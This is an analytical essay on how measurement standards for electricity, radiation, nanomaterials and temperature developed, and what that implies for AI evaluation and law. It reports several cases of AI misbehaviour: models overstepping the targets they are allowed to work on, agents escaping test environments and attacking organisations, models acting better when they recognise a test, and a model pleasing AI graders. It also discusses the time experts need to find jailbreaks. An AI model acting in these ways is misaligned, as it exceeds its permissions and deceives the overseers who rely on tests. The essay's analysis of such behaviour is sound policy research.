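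The evidence on permanent institutions is clearer. The US legislated on electrical units without a national laboratory. The OECD, the EU's Joint Research Centre and several old national laboratories worked on nanomaterials from the beginning, but many measurement methods are still missing, so institutions are not enough. They seem to matter most once units exist, for keeping national units from drifting apart.

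Delays caused by war made up a fairly small part of the total time. The Second World War postponed the return to absolute electrical units from 1940 to 1948, or 8 of the 87 years.

The X-ray committee did not meet between 1937 and 1950, and Taylor records that many of its original members had died or been killed by then. Without that gap, absorbed dose would still have taken 45 years, and progress on nanomaterials has also been slow without a world war. The Second World War also produced the reactors that made a better quantity necessary, so it could have sped up the work overall.

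Users mostly resisted changes to units they already had. Radiologists' attachment to the roentgen is the main reason its definition stayed the same in 1953, but the committee still added the rad that year. For electricity, Silsbee quotes a British committee that in 1928 wanted to adopt absolute units immediately, because the difficulties "will increase with each year of delay". The international committee recommended the change in 1929 despite German objections. Measurement work and the war took up most of the next 19 years, so resistance explains little of that delay.

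Resistance also doesn't explain the slowest step in radiation, the 24 years between the laboratory comparison of 1931 and the East German limit. During that time, governments mostly left the matter to the professions. The National Committee on Radiation Protection's *Regulation of Radiation Exposure by Legislative Means* (1955) gave recommendations on regulating exposure by law and described itself as something of a departure from the committee's earlier, more technical reports.

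The number of quantities affects how long the work takes because each one needs its own definition, instruments and comparisons. Electricians could start with resistance alone. Radiation needed exposure, then absorbed dose, then two weighted doses. Nanomaterials need tests of size, surface area, dustiness, dissolution and several kinds of harm. But even a single nanomaterial test can take a long time to develop. The dissolution guideline took 13 years, more than four times as long as the X-ray committee took to define the roentgen.

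The thing being measured can also change while people are working out how to measure it. Copper wire changed little between 1860 and 1890, but X-ray machines had reached a million volts by 1937, and the committee had to rewrite the roentgen's definition. The OECD's working party took on newer "advanced materials" in 2018, and the OECD told its Council that implementing many parts of its nanomaterials recommendation "will always be a moving target".

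### What three cases cannot settle

Four of these causes vary together across the three fields, so comparing the fields makes it almost impossible to separate them. Electricity had strong commercial demand, a good theory, one main quantity to measure at first and a stable object of measurement. Nanomaterials had weak demand, no agreed measure of dose, many quantities and a changing object. X-rays were somewhere in between. Any one of the four causes, or a mixture of them, could explain most of the difference in speed.

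Comparisons within a field are more informative than comparisons across fields because they hold more constant. In Washington in 1910, for example, the delegates' standards for the ohm agreed much better than their silver voltameters did. The same laboratories worked on both for the same industry, so neither demand nor institutions can explain the difference.

Particle size is a similar case. It is a single property, and defining length requires no new theory, yet the OECD had no guideline for measuring particle size in nanomaterials until 2022. The delay was probably largely because the grains are irregular and clump together, although a shortage of money could have had the same effect.

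Three cases are also too few to give a reliable average, and they are not a random sample. They are well known partly because people made progress. Attempts at standardisation that failed completely are less likely to have a published history, so a full sample would probably include many that never produced a standard. The cases aren't independent either, since the physicists who defined the roentgen used a unit of charge that electrical scientists had already worked out. The measurement infrastructure for nanomaterials is still unfinished, so its lead time can only grow.

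The rows of the table are not exactly comparable across the three fields. The "agreed definition" is a unit for electricity and radiation but a legal category for nanomaterials. The laws also differ in purpose. Electrical laws set units for trade, radiation laws limited the dose a worker could receive, and REACH mainly requires companies to provide information. Rough measurements are often good enough for providing information, so REACH's 14 years do not show that nanomaterials were easier to measure than X-rays.

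### A check against thermometers

Temperature measurement has a longer history than any of the three. *The emergence of temperature scales* (Machin, 2026) dates the first sealed, modern-style thermometers to Florence in 1654. Makers could choose their own fixed points, such as the temperature on the hottest day in Florence, and a conversion table from about 1789 lists 28 scales.

In 1776 the Royal Society of London appointed a committee of seven to settle the fixed points of thermometers. According to the University of Cambridge's *Royal Society committee on thermometry*, even the best thermometers differed by 2 or 3 degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. The committee found two main causes. Water boils at different temperatures as air pressure changes, and the mercury in a thermometer's stem may be cooler than the mercury in its bulb.

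In its 1777 report, the committee set a standard pressure and recommended surrounding the whole column of mercury with steam. It also found day-to-day differences that it could not explain. As with the ohm, a committee quickly produced something workable without understanding every source of error.

The temperature case also helps separate the role of theory from that of demand, which the other three cases could not do. People used thermometers for nearly two centuries before William Thomson worked out a scale that did not depend on any particular substance. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* draws on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* to explain how experimenters managed without such a scale. To tell whether mercury or air expanded evenly with temperature, they needed a thermometer they already trusted.

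In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault avoided this circle by testing only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by more than 5 °C, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 °C of each other. This was a good reason to prefer air thermometers, though it did not prove that they gave the true temperature. Measurement is therefore harder without a theory, but still possible.

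Industry needed a temperature scale for furnaces and refrigeration, but the international scale of 1887 covered only −24 to 100 °C. Hugh Callendar showed in 1886 that the electrical resistance of platinum could be used to measure temperatures over a much wider range, but no international scale used it until 1927. In a chapter of Maas and Schatz's *Physics as a Calling, Science for Society* (2013), the historian Dirk van Delft asks why this took forty years.

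The national laboratories of Germany, Britain and the US wanted a practical thermometer for industry. Physicists at Leiden, who specialised in extreme cold, wanted to base the scale on the slower but more fundamental gas thermometer. By the 1920s they were arguing about hundredths of a degree. Leiden put the boiling point of oxygen at −182.95 °C and the Germans put it at −183.00 °C. The final scale used −182.97 °C.

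The First World War prevented a meeting planned for Berlin in September 1914. An American official wrote in 1924 that the laboratories had practically agreed on the essentials by 1914, so the last 13 years added little to the scale itself. Van Delft thinks industrial demand decided the outcome.

The three laboratories calibrated instruments by the American draft during the war, without waiting for a treaty. Germany put its own temperature scale into law in August 1924, three years before the international scale existed.

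## What AI evaluations measure today and what the law already asks of them

Governments have started writing AI evaluation into law the way the US Congress did with the volt in 1894, before laboratories agreed on how to measure it. By late 2026 AI evaluation had reached the first two milestones and part of the fifth:

| Milestone | AI evaluation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Practical need | Reached: AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers |
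| Provisional measure | Reached: there are many tests, but models quickly outgrow them |
| Agreed definition | Not reached: "capability" has no agreed measurand |
| Agreement between laboratories | Barely begun: government institutes have run joint exercises |
| Entry into law | Partly reached: laws require tests and reports but set no limit on a score |
| Legal decision that rests on the measure | Not reached: the EU was preparing its first investigations |

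### What an evaluation consists of

An AI evaluation gives a system a set of tasks and scores what it does. A *benchmark* is an evaluation with fixed tasks and scoring rules, so that people can compare systems. The evaluator also chooses the prompt that explains each task, the tools the system may use and the limits on its effort, such as how many attempts it gets or how much reasoning it may write before answering. A program called a *harness* passes the tasks to the model, carries out the model's actions and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see.

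These choices can change the result completely. Suppose a model solves a certain programming problem in 30 percent of its attempts. If it gets ten independent attempts, and a checking program picks out any correct solution, its success rate is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97 percent

The 30 percent figure is the relevant one for a customer who needs the right answer the first time, and the 97 percent figure is for a regulator worried about an attacker who can keep trying.

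"Capability" is therefore as loose a term as "the dose from a mammogram". A regulator could define it as what a model does in ordinary use or as the most that anyone can get out of it. The second definition suits dangerous abilities better, but that maximum is harder to measure because someone may later build a better harness and get a higher score from the same model.

Other evaluations test what a system tends to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes one that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the released product, did so 48 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The significance of a zero depends on the number of trials, because a model that oversteps in 3 percent of cases still has about a 5 percent chance of never doing so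 in 100 trials.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, first tried the games on about 500 members of the public. The score depends partly on how many actions a system needs compared with people.

Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard harness and 100 percent with one adapted to OpenAI's models. The standard harness shows the model only the notes it has saved. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

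The earlier GPT-6 Astra had shown the same effect in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Effort made a difference of 45 percentage points with the standard harness and about 3 with the adapted one. The model also did worse at low effort than at none, so more effort did not always help. Anyone reporting the effect of effort on this model would have to say which harness they used.

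The harness explains only part of Astra's high score, although Constantin (2026) attributes the score to it in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The adapted harness preserves the model's own reasoning, and nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that it solves puzzles itself. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and the adapted one to show what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. Similarly, the measured size of NIST's smallest reference particles depends on the method used.

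The choice of harness can also change which model looks best. On the standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 80 percent, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8 percent on the standard harness and 97.5 percent on an adapted one, according to Faisal. A buyer who compared Gemini's adapted score with Claude's standard one would rank Gemini higher, even though Claude scored higher when both used the standard harness.

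If a law required a licence for any model that scored above 85 percent on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra would need a licence with one harness but not with the other. The American rule for television sets avoids this problem by fixing the detector's distance and size, and a law based on a benchmark would have to fix the harness, the effort and the number of attempts just as exactly. But a fixed harness could soon underestimate what people can do with a model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built around a freely available model, that ran on a single graphics card and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together, so a regulator could not rely on banning any one of them.

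A low score can also mislead. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous. The same model had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the low score to the harness. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

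The benchmark was also useful for only a short time. Leading models scored under 1 percent earlier in 2026, according to a blog post by MindStudio, a software company. The test came out in March, and by September a model had reached 99.9 percent with the adapted harness. Under those conditions, at least, the test can no longer show whether the next model is better. ARC Prize plans a successor for early 2027, but scores on the two tests will not be on the same scale. By contrast, the British Association's coils were slightly off, but an engineer could still use them to compare a cable laid in 1865 with one laid in 1880.

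### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests leading AI models. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, CAISI researchers Keller, Steed and Bergman write that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". They add that evaluations often lack estimates of uncertainty, a human baseline, enough detail for others to judge the result, and evidence that the result holds outside the test. Evaluators also need to know how far a model's training data overlaps with the test questions, and when they can trust one AI system to grade another.

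Much of the list concerns *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Keller and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that records how often a model answers mathematics problems correctly, a result people then report as "mathematical reasoning". Accuracy on these problems may correlate with reasoning ability, but that correlation has to be demonstrated.

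*Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) examined how often benchmark designers do this. A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Many set out to measure concepts whose definition is disputed, and only about 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. The review covers published papers, so it provides little evidence about the private tests that AI companies and governments run, which could be better or worse.

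A more direct check is to write new questions that a model cannot have seen. Researchers at Scale AI did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They wrote about 1,200 new problems of similar difficulty and gave both sets to the same models. Some models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Nobody could have told from the original scores alone which models' arithmetic was overrated.

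The problem is harder for properties such as "alignment" (roughly, doing what people intend). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6 percent on the alignment part of a benchmark called GDPx, about four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which the model asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes these results but calls the model "pretty misaligned", because it often misses what the user wants and seems good at pleasing AI graders. This is one writer's impression, though it draws on many users' reactions. Both judgements could be right, since "alignment" is used for both asking permission and understanding a request, which are different things.

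CAISI and NIST began publishing guidance on such problems in 2026. A draft from January, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. A second document, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider range of questions the benchmark represents.

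The difference matters even for a simple test. Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly and gives the same answers every time. Its accuracy on those 200 questions is exactly 70 percent. If the questions are a random sample of a larger set, however, its accuracy on the larger set has a standard uncertainty of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 3.2 percentage points

and could easily be anywhere from 64 to 76 percent. Repeating the test would not narrow that range, but adding questions would. The figure also leaves out any effect of the harness, which for GPT-6.2 Astra was about nine times as large. Like the probable error of the first ohm, it describes the scatter and misses the larger problem.

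### Government testing bodies

In November 2023, Britain set up the first government institute for testing advanced AI, now called the AI Security Institute. It is a research body, not a regulator. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes tests of more than thirty models. On cybersecurity tasks suited to an apprentice, models succeeded about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024.

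The institute also measured how long its experts needed to find a *universal jailbreak*, a method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards. For misuse in biology, this took 10 minutes with one model and more than 7 hours with another released six months later. Hours of expert work are a more stable scale than the percentage of tasks solved, because a stronger safeguard takes longer to break and the scale has no maximum. But the result depends on who the experts are and what they already know, much as the erythema dose depended on the doctor. Someone with a different approach might also have found the later model easier to break.

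The closest thing to an international comparison comes from a network that launched in November 2024 with ten members, including Britain, the US, Japan and the European Commission. In December 2025 the members added "measurement" and "evaluation" to the network's name and dropped "safety institutes". In an exercise published in July 2025, several members tested AI agents on cybersecurity, fraud and leaks of sensitive information. They wanted to find problems in their methods, not to rank the models or certify a result. The exercise resembles the 1910 meeting in Washington, where the delegates also looked for faults in their methods, but it does not yet reach the fourth milestone, agreement between laboratories.

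AI laboratories can send each other identical copies of a model and a harness, whereas those delegates' coils of wire could change on the voyage. If two institutes run the same files with the same settings, most of any difference between their results should come from chance. Agreement between the results would show that the procedure is repeatable, but not that it measures a dangerous ability.

### What the European Union requires

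The EU's AI Act has separate rules for *general-purpose models*, which can do many kinds of task, and adds duties for those that pose a "systemic risk". A model falls into this group if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. For today's language models, a common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and the tokens are the pieces of text it uses. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the limit.

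Training computation is a crude proxy measure. A company or inspector can work it out without measuring the harm, as with the thickness of lead around an early X-ray tube. But GPT-6 Astra had used the same amount of training whether it scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent. The Act allows for this to some extent, since a company can argue that its model does not belong in the group, and the Commission can add a smaller model based on other criteria, including benchmark results. Crossing the limit brings more duties, not a ban, so a mistake matters less than it would if companies were barred from selling models above the limit.

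A company whose model is in the group must evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act sets no score at which a model becomes too dangerous to sell. For AI systems in high-risk uses such as recruitment, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not give a number. It also requires the Commission to encourage metrology bodies and others to develop ways of measuring accuracy.

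Since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, restrict the model's sale, order its withdrawal and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore use an evaluation as evidence for a binding decision, which the company could challenge in the same courts that annulled the titanium dioxide classification. The Commission would have to explain its choice of harness at least as carefully as the chemicals committee should have explained its choice of density.

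The first cases look likely to concern lab incidents instead. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments. OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats this as the first test of the Act's enforcement.

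*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk properly. That would be a breach of a duty of care, which the Commission could try to prove from records of what the companies knew and did, without showing that either model had scored above a limit.

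The companies may also have a defence unrelated to measurement, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the Act covers such cases.

### What American states require

The main state laws on advanced AI also rely on duties to publish and report:

| Law | In force | Whom it covers | Main duties |
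|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Mainly developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Due in January 2027 | Large developers of similar models | Publish safety plans; report incidents within 72 hours |
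| Texas, TRAIGA | January 2026 | Developers and users of AI more generally | Do not build or use AI with certain harmful intentions |

Liability under the Texas law depends mainly on what a company intended. Testing matters mostly as a defence, because a company that finds a violation through its own adversarial testing may avoid a penalty.

California's law comes closer to giving a score legal force. A large developer has to explain in its framework how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, including any thresholds it uses. Failing to follow the published framework is a violation, for which the state can seek up to $1 million. Suppose a company promises in its framework to withhold any model that completes more than half of a set of cyberattack tasks, then releases one that completed 60 percent. The state could rely on the company's own test, just as the American buyer relied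 on the accuracy that a German manufacturer had guaranteed for its wattmeters. The company would find it hard to dispute a method it had chosen. But a company can protect itself by writing a vague framework, and two companies can promise quite different things.

New York City has a law with a much more exact measurand, though for a narrower purpose. Since July 2023 the city has required employers who use automated tools to screen job candidates to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. For a tool that selects or rejects people, the auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the ratio for women is

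0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

Two auditors with the same records should get the same ratio. The employer has to publish it, but the law sets no minimum. The city can therefore punish an employer for skipping the audit but not for a low ratio.

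## Does the history imply decades of waiting for AI evaluation?

No authority has yet banned an AI model, or fined its maker, because of a test score. The histories of electricity, radiation and nanomaterials suggest an argument that none will be able to for decades:

1. A binding judgment needs a settled measurement.
2. Settling a measurement took decades in other fields.
3. AI evaluation has barely begun.
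4. Nothing will make AI evaluation develop much faster than those fields did.

If all four premises are true, binding judgments based on AI evaluations are decades away. The weakest premise is the first.

### Whether the law has to wait for a settled measurement

Laws on electricity, ionizing radiation and nanomaterials usually came before the measurement infrastructure was complete. Germany, for example, could fine electricity suppliers from 1902, when its volt still differed from the American one.

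Cars are a similar case. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how efforts to make driving safer focused first on drivers' mistakes and only later on "crashworthiness", or how well a car protects people in a crash. The US passed a vehicle safety law in 1966, and by the early 1980s enforcement had led to the recall of millions of vehicles and tyres. The meaning of crashworthiness was still changing, and in Europe it later came to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists.

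Lawmakers can also write a rule that needs less measurement. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on environmental health rules, gives the example of the Delaney Clause of 1958, which barred the FDA from approving any food additive shown to cause cancer in people or animals at any dose. The agency did not have to work out how the risk varied with the dose. But the clause could ban additives that were harmless in normal amounts, and critics said so when the FDA used it against artificial sweeteners after studies on rats.

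The EU courts annulled titanium dioxide's classification as a suspected carcinogen, which could be cited in support of the premise. But the Court of Justice objected to a gap in the committee's reasoning, which the committee could probably have filled without a new experiment. A court reviewing an AI evaluation would probably ask similar questions, such as why the regulator chose a particular harness or allowed ten attempts instead of one.

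Agreeing on how to measure a hazard also doesn't settle how great the risk is or what to do about it. In the 1970s and early 1980s, American agencies reached very different estimates of risk from the same studies because they made different assumptions about how to extrapolate from high doses in animals to low doses in people. A 1983 report from the National Academy of Sciences recommended separating *risk assessment*, which estimates the harm, from *risk management*, which decides what to do about it. The disagreements continued, including over radiation, where nobody involved was disputing how to measure the absorbed dose. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its assumption that every dose of radiation, however small, adds some risk of cancer.

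The premise is true only in a weaker form, which is that a binding judgment needs a measurement fit for purpose and reasons a judge can check.

### How long a usable measure takes

The committees on electrical units and X-rays each produced a workable unit in three years, and the EU had a definition of nanomaterials five years after the OECD began its work. Most of the decades went into improving and extending these measures. If we count from November 2024, when governments formed their network of testing institutes, the same pace would give a workable definition of some dangerous AI ability between late 2027 and late 2029.

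That estimate could easily be too optimistic. A model's ability to carry out a cyberattack is probably harder to define than the resistance of a wire, and even the OECD's test of how fast a powder dissolves took thirteen years.

Microsoft's June 2025 report, *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, gives some support to the longer estimate. Based on case studies of eight fields, it finds that strict testing before sale, as with aircraft, medicines, medical devices and nuclear plants, relies on decades of regulatory infrastructure and detailed technical standards. In cybersecurity and bank stress testing, authorities may use tests more to learn about risks than to trigger enforcement.

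However, the strict fields began regulating before they had that infrastructure. The US began to certify aircraft and license pilots under a 1926 law, 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight and long before engineers had good statistics on how often parts failed. Microsoft also notes that strict regimes often followed well-documented failures, so those failures may have influenced the timing of regulation more than the state of measurement did.

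Microsoft draws a different lesson from nanotechnology, which is that risk thresholds are hard to set in the abstract when a technology has many uses. *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Dionne's case study on nanotechnology, lists uses in drug delivery, batteries, clothing and food packaging. According to Microsoft's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, regulators need to assess the risk of each use because the way particles are delivered differs so much between them. Microsoft wants the risks of AI to be assessed for each use too, alongside tests of the models themselves.

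Microsoft is an interested party because it develops and sells AI, and rules that focus on each use would shift some testing from the companies that build models to their customers. Independent experts wrote the case studies, but Microsoft brought them together and drew the general lessons.

The EU's experience with nanomaterials also shows a drawback of this approach. Separate EU laws on cosmetics, biocides and other products can give the same powder different legal statuses. Some AI risks also appear before anyone has chosen a use for the system. The AI agents that attacked other organisations in the summer of 2026 did so while their makers were still testing them.

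### How far AI evaluation has come

AI evaluators sometimes compare their field with early aviation, when pioneers were mostly trying to get planes to fly at all. On this view, evaluators should first agree on standard methods and learn how far to trust the results, and the law can rely on those methods afterwards.

The comparison with aircraft is weaker for dangerous abilities, because a regulator wants to know the most a model could do, whereas an airline only needs to know that a plane can safely fly a given distance. To show that a model cannot carry out an attack, evaluators would have to cover every prompt, harness and kind of extra training that someone might try, but they can test only some of them.

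There are two ways to make the problem easier. One is to look for demonstrations, since a single success proves that a model can do something. But when evaluators search for a dangerous ability and find nothing, people tend to treat the result as proof of safety, especially if a product's release depends on it. The other way is to restrict the conditions of use, as engineers do when they certify a wing only for certain speeds and temperatures. A company could limit the tools and data its model can reach and test it within those limits, though an AI product meets far more varied conditions than a wing does.

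So AI evaluation has barely begun to show what models cannot do, but it can already show some of what they can do.

Weidinger and colleagues compare AI evaluation with established sciences and find it immature in other ways. Scientists in those fields refine their instruments over time, whereas AI researchers produce benchmarks quickly and expect them to be much less useful within months. Up to December 2023, less than 6 percent of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system, though the share may have grown in the three years since.

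AI systems are hard to measure partly because developers design them for an open-ended range of uses, the same input can produce different outputs, and risks such as emotional dependence may develop only over months of conversation. Weidinger and colleagues suggest breaking vague concepts into measurable parts. For "misinformation", researchers would separately test whether the model's statements are true, study whether users believe them, and track how they spread through wider networks. Radiation scientists did something similar when they replaced a single "dose" with several quantities.

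They also want evaluators to learn from what happens after release. After regulators authorised COVID-19 vaccines, for example, a database of reported side effects helped reveal cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. This led to a warning and a change in the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17. The original tests had been good enough for a binding decision, and regulators used later evidence to improve it.

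### What could make AI evaluation faster or slower

AI evaluation has some advantages that the older fields lacked. Laboratories can copy a test exactly, at almost no cost.

Money should also be less of a problem. Weidinger and colleagues warn that evaluation is now expensive, citing HELM, a large set of benchmarks from Stanford. Testing 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, even though two companies let the researchers use their models for free. But the US planned to spend at least $500,000 at NIST just to catch up on X-ray standards for mammography. AI companies could spend far more than either amount if they chose to or the law required it.

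AI can also do much of the work, and formal verification shows how much faster that can be. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, with a computer checking every step of the proof. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

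The seL4 proof proved more than Claude's proofs do, because it showed that the code does everything its specification requires. Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points, each a small test program that feeds data into a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs rule out crashes and similar errors for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one kind of computer. Still, if each library needed only a hundredth of the work that seL4 did, verifying all 123 would have taken people about 25 person-years.

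Mathematics provides another example. In 2024, mathematicians began a project to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which they expected to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof in 11 days.

In all these cases someone had already stated exactly what to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, fits on one line. Stating what to prove takes more work for software, and people still do part of it. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents at Google DeepMind to verify the security of the messaging system Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof without help, but the result depends on about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and the properties to prove, and people guided the writing of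 those properties. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the specification becomes the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the Signal project fits their account.

Laboratories that evaluate AI have no agreed definition of, for example, "able to carry out a serious cyberattack", and no computer can check whether a proposed definition is good. AI could probably take over running the tests, repeating them in other laboratories and looking for faulty questions, but it may help much less with deciding what to measure.

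*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. When Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. These are first results, and the gap could narrow quickly. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving fast and plan to repeat the test regularly.

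They also expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology. The OECD published its dissolution test about 16 months after experts first commented on a draft, and the American radiation rule took effect 19 months after it was proposed. Faster laboratory work would not have shortened either period much.

Other features of AI could make evaluation slower than measurement in the older fields:

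- **Models change within months.** An OECD guideline typically takes two to five years, so a test validated on today's models would come into use on much newer ones. Even a small change to a model can alter how safe it is, whereas the physics of radiation stays the same.
- **Models may behave differently during a test.** A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. As with the error in the first ohm, repeating the test would not reveal this.
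- **The makers control the models.** They decide what outsiders can examine, unless the law intervenes. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* describes how toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont found signs of harm from PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals, in about 1961. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up.

The fourth premise is therefore wrong about the laboratory work, which AI can speed up greatly, but it may well be right about agreeing on definitions and writing rules.

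### Four kinds of judgment

How long regulators must wait depends on what they want to decide. The ranges below are inferred from the dates in the three histories, and they could easily be wrong.

| Judgment | Example | Years from late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to test and report | Fining a company that skipped a required test | 0 to 2 |
| Threshold with a wide margin | Blocking a model that scores far above a limit | 2 to 6 |
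| Ranking of models | Buying only the model least able to assist an attack | 4 to 10 |
| Numerical claim of safety | Requiring less than one serious failure per million uses | More than 10, perhaps never |

**Duties to test and report** need very little measurement, because an authority only has to show that a company failed to run a test or hid the result. Such duties are already law in the EU and California. The range allows time to investigate a company and defend the decision in court.

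**Thresholds** need a fixed test and a margin wide enough to cover its errors. Suppose a law bans the release of any model that can complete more than half of a set of 200 cyberattack tasks. If a model completes 60 percent, the authority can prove a breach with 95 percent confidence, because it needs a margin of only about 6 percentage points to allow for chance. A company whose model completes 40 percent cannot prove that it complies, because a better harness might add 30 points, as one did for GPT-6.2 Astra on puzzle games. To allow for both chance and a better harness, the company would need a score of about 15 percent or less, and somebody might still build a harness that adds more than 30 points.

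The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal. An authority that has to prove breaches could start with the ones it can clearly demonstrate, but if companies had to prove compliance, many harmless models would fail. Lead shielding made wide safety margins cheap for X-rays, but withholding an AI model could be expensive for its maker, so companies will probably dispute how wide the margin should be.

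The lower figure of two years applies if a government agrees on the test while writing the regulation, and the regulation takes about as long as the American radiation rule did. The upper figure of six years is the time from the start of the OECD's work on nanomaterials to the first EU law that used the new definition.

Rankings are harder because the leading models often have similar scores, and changing the harness can change their order. A fair legal ranking would have to hold under any reasonable choice of harness, which requires the kind of agreement that X-ray laboratories reached six years after their committee first met. Nanomaterial laboratories reached partial agreement after ten years. That gives 2030 to 2034, counting from the network of 2024, plus two years because the models keep changing.

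**Numerical claims of safety** ask the most of a measurement. If a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails with probability p on each use, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a model fails less than once in a million uses therefore takes about 3 million trials without a failure. A company could run that many, but it would be hard to make them representative of what millions of people will ask, including those who want the model to fail. If the model also behaves better whenever it recognises a test, even 3 million trials without a failure would provide little evidence about ordinary use.

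Even for radiation, scientists still cannot directly measure the effect of very low doses. A government could adopt a safety figure for AI by convention, as radiation regulators do with effective dose, but a company could then meet the required figure without anyone knowing how often its model fails. For a narrow system with a limited set of inputs, researchers might develop a sound figure much sooner.

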